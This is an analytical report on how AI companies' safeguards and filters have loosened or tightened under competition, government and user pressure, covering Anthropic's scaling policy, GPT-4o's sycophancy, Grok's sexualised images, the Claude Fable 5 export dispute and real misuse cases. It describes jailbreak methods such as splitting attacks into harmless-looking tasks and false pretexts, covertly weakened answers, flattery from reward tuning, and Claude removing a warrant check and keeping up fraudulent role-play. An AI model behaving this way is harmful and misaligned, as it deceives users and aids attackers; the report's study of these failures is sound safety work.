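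Anthropic had a similar exception before OpenAI did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, broadened this to cases where another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections.

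In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. The old policy implied that the company would stop training or releasing more capable models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. The new one separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several stronger protections, including security that could stop a state from stealing a model, are now only recommendations.

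Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests couldn't clearly establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which weakened the case for action by the whole industry.
- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and economic growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.

Competition is common to these reasons. Anthropic argues in the current version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

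The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund think it's better for the company to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

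Anthropic itself says competition played a role in this case. But the company weakened a promise about future models and didn't lower the protections it already had. It still commits to filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some made their commitments depend on what competitors do.

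### The pull of user approval

Two other decisions show how a company's wish to please or attract users can affect a model's behaviour.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The problem arose from the same kind of training that produces refusals, in which developers combine several reward signals and the balance between them shapes the model, though it wasn't a case of a weaker filter or fewer refusals.

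OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before release, the automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the update because of the trial users' positive response.

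The company finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to block future launches over behavioural problems, even when trial users like the model.

OpenAI's account shows that user approval outweighed its testers' doubts. It doesn't mention revenue, computing costs or a rival, so a commercial motive can only be inferred. But user approval is commercially valuable, and in this case rewarding it unintentionally weakened another trained behaviour.

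The evidence of a commercial motive is stronger for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that xAI embraced sexualised material to attract more users and ignored internal warnings. Its chatbot Grok was trailing ChatGPT in Apple's app rankings at the time, according to The Independent, and Musk reportedly told engineers to emphasise sexual features that would keep people using it. A source told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that Musk had pushed back against guardrails. Several members of xAI's small safety team left in the weeks before the scandal that followed.

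By January 2026, people were using Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Researchers found that it was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. xAI responded in two steps:

- On 9 January it limited image generation to paying subscribers. This was a restriction on who could use the tool, not on what they could ask for.
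- On 14 January X, the social network that includes Grok, announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Channels TV (2026) reports that this applied to paying subscribers too. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted that, according to multiple reports, people could still edit images this way.

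The evidence that xAI was permissive in order to compete comes from journalists and people inside the company, not from xAI's own statements. It is more detailed than the evidence about GPT-4o, but the product was permissive by design, so it doesn't show that competition made xAI weaken an existing filter. The later restrictions followed an international backlash, and the block on generating images varies with local law.

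Grok's case also shows that a company can be much stricter about one harm than another. A few months later, Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful biology prompt in RefusalBench.

### Pressure towards stricter safeguards

Computing costs are now a weaker reason to loosen filters, because Anthropic's newest published design is far cheaper to run than its 2025 one. Anthropic says it could put its current protections against chemical and biological weapons in place at reasonable cost, even if other companies don't do the same. Companies can still lose business when filters block legitimate customers, though.

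Some companies have released models that refuse more often than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about a third of RefusalBench's prompts about human proteins, but Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Based on the majority of five answers to each prompt, Opus 4.7 refused every prompt that Opus 4.6 had refused, plus 23 that Opus 4.6 had answered. If Anthropic had been responding only to customers' complaints about refusals, it would have made Opus 4.7 refuse less.

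Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression because the new version refused more harmless requests without catching more dangerous ones. But the older versions had already refused every prompt about toxins and tightly controlled organisms, so the test could not have shown an improvement. Opus 4.7's safeguards could be better at stopping disguised requests or just be blocking more biology requests in general.

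OpenAI also made its biology safeguards stricter between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but the stricter safeguards allowed fewer benign requests in SecureBio's test. This pattern fits Talos's complaint that restrictions have tightened as models have become better at cyberattacks.

Competition can also raise standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that had done so by early 2026. Anthropic now commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, but it doesn't promise to delay a release until it has caught up.

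Lawsuits over harm to users and action by regulators also discourage companies from loosening safeguards, because they make a company bear more of the cost of a harmful answer. In the earlier example, a company that expects to pay $100,000 for each harmful answer would no longer gain from unblocking 1,000 harmless requests worth $1 each. This deterrent works best when someone can trace the harm to a particular answer. It protects less against a rare catastrophe, whose damage could far exceed what any company could pay.

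Competition has clearly weakened companies' promises to pause, but filters on biology and cybersecurity have often become stricter, so the documented retreats don't amount to a general loosening of filters. Commercial motives are most visible in flattery and sexual images, where permissive behaviour can attract users and isn't covered by the strictest safety rules.

### Telling a looser filter from a better one

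Customers see fewer harmless requests blocked whether a company makes its filter more accurate or just more lenient. Telling the two apart requires both the rate at which the filter blocks harmless requests and the rate at which it lets harmful ones through. The doubt about Anthropic's retuning of Claude Fable 5's biology filters therefore applies to any announcement that gives only one of these rates.

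Two comparisons from Al Hasan and Biswas's data show why both rates matter. The researchers used OR-Bench, a test set with many harmless prompts that look harmful and a smaller number of toxic ones:

| Older model → newer model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.3 70B | 11.1% → 0.3% | 0.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2 7B → Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9% → 0.8% | 0.3% → 0.2% |

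Both newer models refused fewer harmless prompts, and the drop was larger for Llama. But the newer Llama also gave more harmful answers, while Qwen showed no significant change. The Llama models differ greatly in size as well as age, so the comparison doesn't prove that Meta deliberately loosened its training. Still, a large drop in refusals of harmless prompts can hide a rise in harmful answers.

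False negatives are harder to measure, partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI judges grade every answer. The judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.99, but their estimates of how often each model gave harmful answers had a correlation of 0.36. On one test set, one judge found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.11% of toxic prompts harmfully, and the other found 1.12%. A company could appear to cut its false negatives by a factor of ten by changing the judge.

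Small tests can also miss a real decline. Several models in RefusalBench refused the openly harmful prompts in all 75 attempts, but that result is still consistent with a model failing to refuse almost 5% of the time.

The main laws on advanced AI require companies to disclose how they manage risk, but apparently not how often their filters fail. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act require developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund add that California requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and the EU code calls for safety and security reports. Neither account mentions a duty to publish a filter's false positive or false negative rate. Rules about catastrophic risk would also reveal little about changes in how a model handles flattery or sexual images.

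OpenAI has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The company's voluntary Preparedness Framework provides for Safeguards Reports, which describe how OpenAI designs its protections and checks that they work. An internal safety group reviews these reports and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether to release a model.

Anthropic's voluntary policy requires public Risk Reports every three to six months, with some redactions, and outside review in certain circumstances. Anthropic also commits to keeping its filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, but it sets no numerical standard, so outsiders can't easily check whether a retuned filter still meets that commitment. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that safety frameworks across companies sometimes lack measurable thresholds and truly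 independent audits.

Companies have a legitimate reason not to publish everything, because a list of the harmful requests a filter misses would help attackers. RefusalBench offers a partial solution. It keeps its 15 openly harmful prompts private but publishes the results and a hash of each prompt, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. An operator could do the same with a much larger test set and publish both error rates whenever it changes a filter. Outside auditors with access to the prompts could then confirm that the company used the same test before and after the change, and add new attacks it hadn't prepared for.

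## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was released behind filters?

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a company relying on filters to make a powerful model safe enough to sell. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later because of a US government order, and brought it back on 1 July with a stricter filter. Anthropic has since loosened other parts of the filtering.

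### One model, two products

Anthropic launched one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train competing models on its answers. Claude Mythos 5 didn't have the cybersecurity filters and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for protecting critical software. When a filter flagged a request to Fable in one of Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

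Claude Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. But Mythos 5 was better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell, a skill that could help with gene therapy or with designing dangerous viruses. Anthropic chose not to refine the filter before launch, which it said would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

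Anthropic reported at launch that bug bounty testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though SC Media notes that the testing produced a handful of jailbreaks. One outside tester sent harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

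A thousand hours is a fairly short test. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration, and its filters failed only near the end.

### Hidden limits and a disputed jailbreak

Fable was also designed to give deliberately weakened answers to requests about advanced AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*) and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

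Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

Hiding a limit can make a safeguard harder to attack, because an attacker who doesn't know an attempt has failed can't easily learn from it. But honest users also can't tell a poor answer from a sabotaged one, and outside testers may underestimate the model.

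In the same week, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got Fable to give useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also said that Pliny had got past the model's own refusals but hadn't disabled the separate filters. On this account, Fable's trained refusals could fail without making the release unsafe, because the filters covered the most dangerous topics.

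### The bypass and the export order

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House that people could jailbreak Fable, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico's reporting. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week.

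Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily. Then, on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter imposing export controls, Fortune (2026) reported. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the result as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually affect other AI companies.

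### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detailed public account. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

Administration officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. A senior White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment and news site. The official also said export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. People close to the company dispute that.

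Amazon has said little in public and didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, so the main evidence of its view is Jassy's reported warning and Anthropic's summary of the research.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. In a statement quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the company also warned that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases.

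Independent evidence about Amazon's bypass is scarce, and no outside researcher appears to have published an assessment of it. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the same department that issued the order, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that doesn't settle how serious the bypass was, because Amazon's technique was much narrower than a universal jailbreak. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out", but he was referring to its effect on citizens of allied countries, not to the severity of the bypass.

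Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have extracted, since Fable is much more capable than the models that matched it. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but its post doesn't include the prompts that outsiders would need to check this. To support their claim, the officials would need evidence that the technique reached such abilities, and they have published none. Anthropic therefore has the stronger public case, though it supplied nearly all of the evidence itself.

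### The safety margin in practice

Anthropic called the bypass a borderline case because it unlocked work that Fable's filters had blocked only as a precaution. In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
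| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

The margin protects against jailbreaks by lowering the score at which the filter blocks a request. Suppose a filter rates how dangerous each request is from 0 to 100. A request to write an exploit scores 80, and a routine search for bugs scores 45. Without a margin, the filter blocks scores of 70 or more, so it stops only the exploit request. With a margin, it blocks scores of 40 or more, so it stops both.

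Now suppose a disguise lowers every score by 20. The exploit request falls to 60, which would pass the filter without a margin but not the stricter one. The bug search falls to 25 and passes the stricter filter, but this gives the attacker only the kind of help that a filter without a margin would have allowed anyway.

The margin fails if the disguise is good enough. For example, a disguise that lowers every score by 50 also gets the exploit request through. Anthropic made the margin larger on Fable 5 than on any earlier model, accepting that this would block many more harmless requests.

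### A stricter filter and a severity scale

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also agreed to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks.

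Fable came back with a new filter that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The filter stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't cover variations on the technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a standard way of judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

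- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, reviewers stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise they add the scores to set the level, which they can raise but not lower.

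Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at the time, the capability gain would be above zero and the reviewers would continue. Breadth would score 0 if the technique worked only on this one flaw. Ease of weaponisation would score higher if a single prompt was enough than if the attacker needed many skilled attempts. Discoverability would score 0 if only a trusted researcher knew the technique, and the maximum if it was already public. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain would be zero and the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

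By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would also be CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things. If the officials were right about what the bypass made possible, it would score above zero on capability gain and the other three scores would count. Using the scale would have made it clear to both sides that they needed to establish whether weaker models could do the same things, though it wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

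A filter's failures also receive lower severity ratings on this scale as rival models improve. A jailbreak of Fable could drop from a high level to CJS-0 because a less protected model had become equally capable, even if Anthropic had done nothing to fix the jailbreak. The scale is therefore sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but not for measuring how strong a filter is.

### What the blocking cost users

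At launch, Anthropic said that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false positive rate. It is also an average across all users. If 4% of sessions were about biology and the filter diverted all of them, the figure would be 4%, but biologists would get no biology help from Fable.

The filters affected Fable 5's scores much more on some independent tests than on others. On *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when blocked questions counted as wrong. The lower score moved it from second place to 94th in the rankings of Vals AI, the company that ran the test. On Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks, counting blocked questions as wrong lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.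 *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports these results.

Opus 4.8 correctly answered the questions that make up the gap of nearly 38 points on the science test, so people whose requests fell back to it lost much less than the lower score suggests. But developers whose software connected directly to Fable got a refusal unless they had turned fallback on. Opus was a poorer substitute on longer work. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the filters interrupted about 35% of tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did by itself, while the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus was 17.6%, though some of that gap may reflect differences between the tasks.

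Security staff had similar complaints. One practitioner told SecurityBrief US that legitimate prompts triggered the filters far more often than Anthropic's 5% figure had suggested. Ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, often caused a fallback on their own.

The filters also affected requests that weren't about sensitive subjects. The developer paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1, the next version, scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two are the same model, and the cybersecurity filters caused the difference by interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

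Safeguards also made some outside testing harder. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to submit its private questions under that rule.

### Loosening the filters

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the crude biology filter with a retrained one, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Before retraining it, Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and consulted experts inside and outside the company. Fable could now help with questions about symptoms, lab results and clinical work, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5.

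Within nine weeks of launch, Anthropic had tightened its cybersecurity filter and loosened its biology filter. Government pressure clearly led to the tightening. Users' complaints probably encouraged the loosening, but Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives, so it might have loosened the filter anyway.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the filters on Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, now let anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that its developers write. They still block searches in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. But Anthropic also widened the filters' safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. It still expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

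In one test of Fable 5.1, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan got the model to identify known vulnerabilities in code files and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrated them. The attacker obtained no working exploits. Anthropic says its new policy permits this work, which sounds much like what Amazon reported in June. Amazon's result had contributed to the suspension of both models less than three months earlier.

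The filters became less intrusive again with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Fable 5.1 had kept Fable 5's biology safeguards. If the two measurements are comparable, biology blocks are now about 9% of their level at launch (0.15 × 0.60).

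### Did Anthropic publish the false negatives?

Anthropic published some evidence about missed attacks at most of these changes, but it was rarely a false negative rate.

| Date | Evidence about blocking | Evidence about missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, launch | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 bounty hours |
| 1 July, return | More harmless coding requests flagged, no figure | Under 1% missed for the reported technique |
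| 7 August, biology update | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A statement that the filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research |
| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | Fewer blocks of defensive work than Fable 5 | Near-complete detection of harmful cybersecurity examples, plus red-teaming |
| 9 November, Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | A statement that the safeguards are as robust as before |

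The August update leaves the clearest gap, in one of the most dangerous areas.

The September evidence is the most complete because it covers both kinds of error. The cybersecurity filters detected essentially everything in Anthropic's set of harmful examples, so that test was too easy to show whether one strong filter is better than another. Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker that could call the model up to 400 times per task and go back to an earlier point after being blocked. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

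Fable 5.1's trained refusals were slightly weaker than Fable 5's when tested without the filters. Without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.3% of harmful requests, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its chatbot site, both rates were about 0.5%.

Outside testers found a weakness that a false negative rate wouldn't capture. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities, and never got a complete one from Fable alone. But in ten sessions, its testers split the task into requests that were each educational or defensive, which Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced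 comparable results without Fable's help.

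## What harm has got past safeguards in real use?

Splitting an attack into harmless-looking requests, as Trajectory Labs did with Fable 5.1, had already worked against real targets. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

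The hackers got past Claude's refusal training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software then divided the attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

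Claude's mistakes hindered the hackers. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results.

Anthropic eventually detected the group's activity because of its volume and persistence. Over ten days, it traced the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and warned victims. It later improved its cybersecurity filters. Account monitoring ended the group's use of Claude, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

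### Refusals that attackers worked around

Later cases follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These five show how differently the safeguards performed:

| Operation | What refusals and filters did | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources | Tip from outside investigators |
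| Election manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | Claude refused several requests, and the user negotiated milder wording | Internal detection |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | No refusal reported | Tip from OpenAI |
| Guided weapons project in Yemen | Safeguards blocked many requests but missed others that hid their purpose | Internal investigation |
| Grant application to make a virus more transmissible | The biology filter blocked it | The block led to an investigation |

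The Yemeni group used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Its members had spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project.

Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian malware developer's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small pieces. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude at first refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in that group of cases.

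Account bans ended all nine influence operations in the report, at least on the accounts Anthropic had found. The report mentions refusals in only two of the nine, and in both the user found another way to continue. Anthropic discovered seven of the operations through its own monitoring and investigations, and the other two through tips.

These numbers make refusals look weaker than they are, because threat reports leave out people who give up after the first refusal and mostly describe those whom refusals didn't stop.

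OpenAI and Google also rely on banning accounts. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that in October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns. The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was the recruits' own research, which no filter on ChatGPT could have stopped.

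Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that state-linked hackers posed as security experts to get help from Gemini. Google says its protections for Gemini include filters, safeguards within the model and the disabling of malicious accounts. It also reports finding an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one that uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes AI helped develop. Its discovery may have prevented a large attack.

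### What a ban can't undo

Banned users can come back. The grant application in the table came through a platform that resold access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator regained access within days. The operator then changed the platform's software to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

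Stolen credentials make monitoring harder. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political groups using other customers' API keys, the codes that identify whose software is calling the model. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list.

A ban also doesn't remove what someone has already built. A consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards, and at the consultant's request, Claude removed a warrant check from the part that writes reports on individuals. The system runs on the service's own computers with a local model, so banning the consultant had no effect on it.

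A ban from one service also doesn't stop attackers from using others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers using several companies' models for different parts of an operation. Companies can reduce this problem by sharing information, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case.

### Safeguards that weaken over long conversations

Some of the most serious alleged harms involve people who weren't trying to misuse a chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

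A model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation. If its safety training consists mostly of short exchanges, a conversation with hundreds of messages is very different from what it was trained on. The model may also follow the pattern of its earlier replies. Qi and colleagues found that a model that had begun a harmful answer tended to continue it. Their experiment covered only single answers, but something similar could happen over many messages.

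OpenAI made this statement in the same month that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in Raine's conversations for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its protections. If both accounts are accurate, the moderation system detected the danger and ChatGPT often responded as intended, but neither ended the conversations or brought in another person.

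In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to go wrong. OpenAI chose and graded these tests itself. An average for long conversations also doesn't show whether reliability keeps falling as a conversation gets longer. A tester could check this by making the same request at the tenth, hundredth and thousandth message and comparing the answers.

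OpenAI has also added protections that don't depend on the model's replies, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The reminders could reduce the problem directly by shortening conversations, if people follow them. In August 2026 the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails.

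### What the lawsuits allege

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Their main claim is that the company told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The complaints accuse ChatGPT of:

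- encouraging or assisting violence and suicide, or failing to discourage them
- reinforcing paranoia and delusions
- giving dangerous medical advice.

The states also say that some guardrails are easy to get around and that OpenAI released models without enough safety testing. They say ChatGPT flatters users and imitates human emotion to make them dependent on it. The overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 doesn't establish that OpenAI meant to make users dependent or that flattery caused a particular injury.

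Florida had already sued in June. On the day the eight states sued, the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four cases for people who say OpenAI's products harmed them, adding to about a dozen earlier cases. A separate proposed class action concerns the collection of children's data.

OpenAI told the states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. It also said that no system can be perfect, promised more safeguards, and called for industry-wide rules.

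These filings are one side's account, not court findings that ChatGPT caused a death or a delusion. The suits could produce better evidence than a threat report, because courts can order a company to hand over conversations and internal records. Complete transcripts would show whether the safeguards failed from the start or weakened over time. Proving that the chatbot caused the harm is harder, since someone who talks to it about suicide may already be in danger.

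### Harm without an attack

A safeguard can also fail when nobody tries to break it. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that an app studio in China was using Claude to play characters on more than 20 dating apps. The studio told customers that they were talking to real people and charged them for messages. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 characters in conversations with at least 25,000 people.

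The studio intended to deceive its customers, but it didn't need a jailbreak, because its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but still answered in character, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing inside smaller models.

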